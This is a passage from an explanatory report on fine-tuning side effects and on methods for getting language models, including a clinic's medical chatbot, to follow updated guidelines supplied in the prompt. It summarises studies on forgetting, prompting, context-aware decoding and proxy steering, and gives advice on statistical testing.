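Fine-tuning for a single epoch can also do serious damage if the training answers are short. In *InstructReplay*, Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught new facts to three instruct models of roughly 3 to 4 billion parameters. Each run made one pass over 9,600 question-and-answer pairs, in 300 updates of 32 pairs each. The pairs came either from technical documents on energy and engineering or from recent biomedical articles. The table shows the average effect of standard fine-tuning.

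| Benchmark | Skill | Change in accuracy | Median answer before | Median answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | −44.9 points | 190 words | 20 words |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics | −28.0 points | 242 words | 42 words |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | −36.0 points | 122 words | 54 words |
| HumanEval+ | Writing code | −30.5 points | 46 words | 23 words |
| MMLU | General knowledge | −0.4 points | – | – |

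Scores on the four benchmarks that require a written answer fell by 35 points on average, while MMLU scores stayed within three points of the original in every setting. The researchers scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities the models gave to the answer options, so the models didn't have to write anything. The models apparently kept most of their general knowledge but no longer wrote the kind of answers the other benchmarks needed.

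Shi and colleagues attribute this to the style of the training answers. These averaged about 30 tokens, while the original models' answers to general instructions averaged about 340. One fine-tuned model, when asked for a letter in lowercase urging a friend to vote, replied with a single sentence that began with a capital. Across 60 fine-tuned models, those whose answers had shortened the most tended to lose the most accuracy. On BIG-Bench Hard, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of responses, up from 6%.

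Length can't be the whole explanation, though. On IFEval, the models lost 11 points on instructions about length but at least 55 on instructions about structure or specific content. Answers that were much longer than the original model's also failed more often. Short answers are probably the most visible sign of a broader change in how the model responds.

The remedy, InstructReplay, has the original model answer 9,600 general instructions before fine-tuning starts. Each update then combines new facts with an equal number of these saved answers:

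loss = loss on the new facts + 0.25 × average KL(original model ‖ new model)

The second term compares the two models' probabilities at each token of the saved answers. It cut the average decline across all five benchmarks from 28.1 points to 2.4. The models also learned the new facts just as well, as their accuracy on the test questions rose by 15.5 percentage points, compared with 15.2 for standard fine-tuning.

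The penalty has to cover the kind of response that the developer wants to preserve. IFEval accuracy fell by 43 points when the penalty covered the short factual answers, by 14 when it covered text that the model had generated without a prompt, and by about 3 when it covered the saved answers to instructions.

LoRA without the remedy lost 13.7 points on average, about half as much as full fine-tuning, but gained only 5.1 points on the new facts. This seems to conflict with the Baseten results, where LoRA did as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks and lost as much instruction-following. The learning rate may explain the difference. Shi and colleagues trained LoRA at 0.0001, a tenth of the rate O'Neill and colleagues found best, so their LoRA models may have forgotten less simply because they trained less.

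A clinic can't apply InstructReplay to a finished model, but it can ask the supplier how long the training answers were and whether anyone tested the model on general instructions afterwards. Shi and colleagues didn't test whether a prompt could restore the longer answers.

In some medical models, changing the prompt doesn't restore step-by-step reasoning. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) tested four medical models on mathematics and general reasoning questions, with either a strict medical prompt or a neutral one that asked for step-by-step reasoning. BioMistral-7B and OpenBioLLM-8B didn't produce proper reasoning chains under either prompt. Med42-8B and Meditron-7B did, so medical training doesn't always have this effect.

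### Telling the model to follow the document

Supplying a new document and telling the model to use it may not be enough to correct a fact. Goyal and colleagues found that Llama 2's reliance on its context fell during instruction tuning even when the prompt told it to answer only from the context or presented the task as reading comprehension. They also give two examples from 2024 in which ChatGPT models answered from memory despite being explicitly told to rely on an article. In one, the model answered Kahlo when the article supported Klimt.

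Other prompts have worked better. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) credits Zhou and colleagues (2023) with two methods of "context-faithful prompting". One presents the passage as somebody's opinion, for example by asking what dose the guideline's author recommends instead of what the right dose is. This probably helps because the question is now about the text, so the model can answer it without contradicting what it learned in training. The other adds worked examples in which the right answer comes from a counterfactual passage.

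A prompt that works on one model may do nothing for another. Bi and colleagues' special prompt, which used the opinion format, helped three of their four models but not Llama 3 8B. Jeripity Venkata found, using one-sentence claims, that newer general models can respond strongly to an instruction to use only the document.

Medical guidelines are harder because the model has to apply a whole recommendation, not just copy an answer. When Zeng and colleagues tested guideline revisions, they also tried telling Qwen3-4B to prioritise the update wherever it conflicted with the old recommendation.

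| Qwen3-4B's responses | Standard prompt | Told to prioritise the update |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically correct | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Kept outdated content | 5.9% | 4.3% |
| Mixed old and new advice | 4.5% | 2.7% |
| Fully incorporated the revision | 58.5% | 59.3% |

The instruction reduced the use of old advice, but the small rise in full incorporation could be chance. The first column suggests why the rise was small. About 41% of responses were incomplete, but at most 10% of all responses kept outdated content or mixed old and new advice, so at least three-quarters of the incomplete ones had some other fault. Common faults were leaving out a condition, applying the advice to the wrong group of patients, and overstating or understating the recommendation's strength. Telling a model to trust the guideline doesn't address these mistakes.

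Two clinicians reviewed 300 responses and judged 144 incomplete, of which 61 were clinically wrong. A clinic should therefore check whether its chatbot gives the whole recommendation, including who it applies to, not only whether it mentions the new dose.

### A correction inside a long prompt

A correction that works in a short prompt may fail in a long one. In *Harnessing the Unseen*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2025) took questions that a model always answered the same way and gave it a passage that either agreed with its answer or contradicted it. They then surrounded the passage with increasing amounts of irrelevant text. When the passage contradicted the model's answer, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B relied more on memory as the prompt grew, and the trend was stronger in Llama. Llama also did worse with contradicting passages than with agreeing ones, by up to 10 points in long prompts.

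The models may have trusted the passage just as much but failed to find the relevant sentence, and so fallen back on what they learned in training. The result is the same for a clinic either way, and removing irrelevant documents and old conversation from the prompt is easy to try.

Where to put the guideline is less clear. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models*, Tao, Hiatt and colleagues (2024) gave nine models up to 50 simple facts about a topic and asked for a description of it. In the longer prompts, about 70% of the statements in the responses came from the supplied facts and the rest came from elsewhere, although nothing in the prompt contradicted what the models had learned in training. When given 25 or more facts, GPT-4o used the first quarter of them most. This suggests putting important material early. But a general description doesn't need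 every fact, and in Xie and colleagues' experiments, Llama2-7B tended to follow the later of two conflicting passages. The clinic would have to try both positions with its own model.

### Studies of medical, legal and financial models

*Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) provides the closest comparison of a specialised model with its general counterpart. It tested Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a version adapted to medicine, on 1,273 medical exam questions, with and without passages retrieved from a collection of medical explanations. With the passages, Gemma's accuracy rose from 46.4% to 47.3% and MedGemma's fell from 53.3% to 51.4%, but neither change was statistically significant.

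The passages did affect the medical model's answers, however. Adding them turned 124 wrong answers into right ones and 148 right answers into wrong ones, so 21% of its answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 24% for the general model. Both models gave nearly identical answers when asked the same question repeatedly, so chance explains little of this. On this rough measure, the medical model was almost as responsive to added text as the general one. But the passages weren't corrections, and some may have been irrelevant, so the comparison doesn't show how either model would treat a new guideline.

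The reward used in training may matter more than the subject. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes a medical agent that looks up evidence before it answers. When the researchers replaced that evidence with material retrieved for other questions, a version trained only on whether its final answers were right lost 5 points of accuracy, while a version also trained to stay faithful to its evidence lost 17. The researchers conclude that the first version largely ignored what it retrieved. That is plausible, but a model that can answer correctly without searching should keep its answer when a search returns something irrelevant. A test with relevant evidence supporting a different answer would be more informative.

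In law, the prompt also has to contain the right version of the statute. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, tested general models on 312 questions about German statutes that had changed. For example, since January 2025 a tenant has been able to object to a landlord's notice by email, which previously required a signed letter. Without access to the amended statutes, models often applied the old rules. Supplying the version in force on the date of the case helped considerably.

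Web search was less reliable, partly because it led models to favour newer law even for older cases. For example, a blood test that police ordered in March 2017 falls under the rules from before the August 2017 amendment. A model told to always follow the newest document would get such cases wrong.

In finance, *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) makes the related point that a report's quality score doesn't show whether the report contradicts its sources.

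None of these studies varies how long or how hard a specialised model trained. O'Neill and colleagues varied the number of epochs but didn't test conflicts between documents and memory, while Goyal and colleagues tracked such conflicts during general instruction tuning. It is therefore unknown whether a medical model trained for eight epochs is harder to correct with a guideline than one trained for two. Giving checkpoints like Baseten's documents that contradict their training would test this directly.

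### Changing how the model chooses its words

An operator who can see the probabilities that a model gives to each possible next token has other options, even if the weights stay fixed. One is context-aware decoding, which dates from 2023. It runs the model twice at every token, once with the document and once with only the question, and amplifies the difference:

score = log p(token | document, question) + α × [log p(token | document, question) − log p(token | question)]

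Suppose the chatbot gives 500 mg a probability of 5% without the new guideline and 40% with it, and the rest goes to 250 mg. Ordinary decoding would favour the old dose, 250 mg. With α = 1, the weight for 500 mg is 0.4²/0.05 = 3.2 and the weight for 250 mg is 0.6²/0.95 = 0.38, so the new dose gets 89% of the total. The method amplifies the large shift that the guideline had already caused.

The drawback is that it also changes answers that were already right. Lee, Park and Lim tested it on six models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters and proposed an alternative that makes two separate comparisons. One replaces the instruction to use the passage with an instruction to ignore it, and the other replaces the passage with an unrelated one:

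score = L + 1.0 × (L − L with the opposite instruction) + 0.5 × (L − L with the unrelated passage)

Here L is the token's log probability under the full prompt. The first comparison gets more weight because the instruction matters mainly when the passage and the model's memory disagree, so amplifying its effect barely changes ordinary answers. The table gives average scores out of 100. The last column shows how many of the correct answers from ordinary decoding each method made wrong when the passage agreed with the facts.

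| Decoding | Passage contradicts memory | Ordinary passage | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.3 | 74.7 | – |
| Context-aware | 68.1 | 72.6 | 7.1% |
| Two comparisons | 67.4 | 75.5 | 3.7% |

The alternative keeps nearly all the benefit without the overall drawback, but it requires running the model three times per token. Average scores on contradictory passages still stayed below 70, so neither method makes a model dependable.

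Another option uses two small models to steer a large one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, fine-tuned one small model to answer from the context and another to answer from memory. At each token, they added the difference between the two to the large model's scores:

score = large model's score + α × (context model's score − memory model's score)

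A positive α makes the large model follow its context more, and a negative α makes it rely more on memory. The table shows how well two large models followed contradictory passages on one set of questions. Scores are out of 100 and give more weight to harder conflicts.

| Method | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Prompting | 53.1 | 52.3 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 67.7 |
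| Two small models | 66.7 | 89.3 |

One suggested explanation for why context-aware decoding fails on large models is that their answers depend too strongly on what they learned in training. But the method raised Qwen's score by 25 points, and Qwen is slightly larger than Llama, so size can't be the only reason.

Steering modestly reduced the Qwen model's general knowledge. Its average on a selection of MMLU subjects fell from 86.5% to 85.2% at α = 1 and to 83.1% at α = 2. The method also worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights aren't public, by adjusting the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens at each step. A clinic that rents its model could therefore use steering if the provider reveals those probabilities, but the clinic would have to train or obtain the two small models.

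All these tests used general instruct models, so the gains may differ for a model trained at length on one subject. The methods also make a model easier to mislead with false documents, as training on counterfactual passages does.

If the specialised training is in a LoRA adapter, the operator might also weaken the adapter. Multiplying its matrices by a number s changes the model's weights from W + BA to W + sBA. Setting s to 0 restores the original model exactly, including its use of context, but removes the specialised training. A value such as 0.5 might keep some of the training and restore some of the original use of context. The studies of context reliance described here don't cover this method, so a clinic that used it would be experimenting.

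### Testing a correction before relying on it

Because results vary so much between models and prompts, the clinic needs to test its own chatbot. Suppose it writes 200 questions where the new guidelines contradict what the model learned, and keeps them separate from the questions used to develop the prompt. With the guideline in the prompt, the chatbot answers 190 correctly, or 95%.

The true rate could be somewhat higher or lower. The Wilson interval, which Buskila also used for exam scores, gives a 95% range for a proportion p measured on n cases:

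[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

If the chatbot answers 95% of 200 test questions correctly, the range for its true accuracy is about 91% to 97%. At 2,000 relevant questions a day, it would give roughly 54 to 180 wrong answers a day. Even a perfect score on 300 questions would be compatible with an error rate of about 1.3%, or about 25 wrong answers a day.

The calculation assumes that the test questions are independent and resemble what users ask. The clinic would learn less from ten rewordings of one question about ceftriaxone than from ten questions about different drugs, so the real uncertainty would be larger than calculated. Zeng and colleagues handled a similar problem by grouping revisions from the same guideline update when they calculated their ranges.

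The test should use the full system prompt, with documents and conversations as long as those in daily use. It should include cases where the user supplies the correction after the chatbot has answered. New rules and formats need their own questions, drawn from the chatbot's normal work. The clinic should also include questions whose answers haven't changed, to check that the chatbot still answers them correctly under the new prompt, and some questions with an irrelevant or unreliable document. Running the same questions on the original general model would show whether the specialised training is part of the problem.

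The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a mistake could do. A clinic might tolerate fifty badly formatted answers a day, but not fifty wrong doses. If the chatbot can't meet the standard for doses, the clinic could use ordinary software to look up the dose in an approved table and use the chatbot only to explain it.
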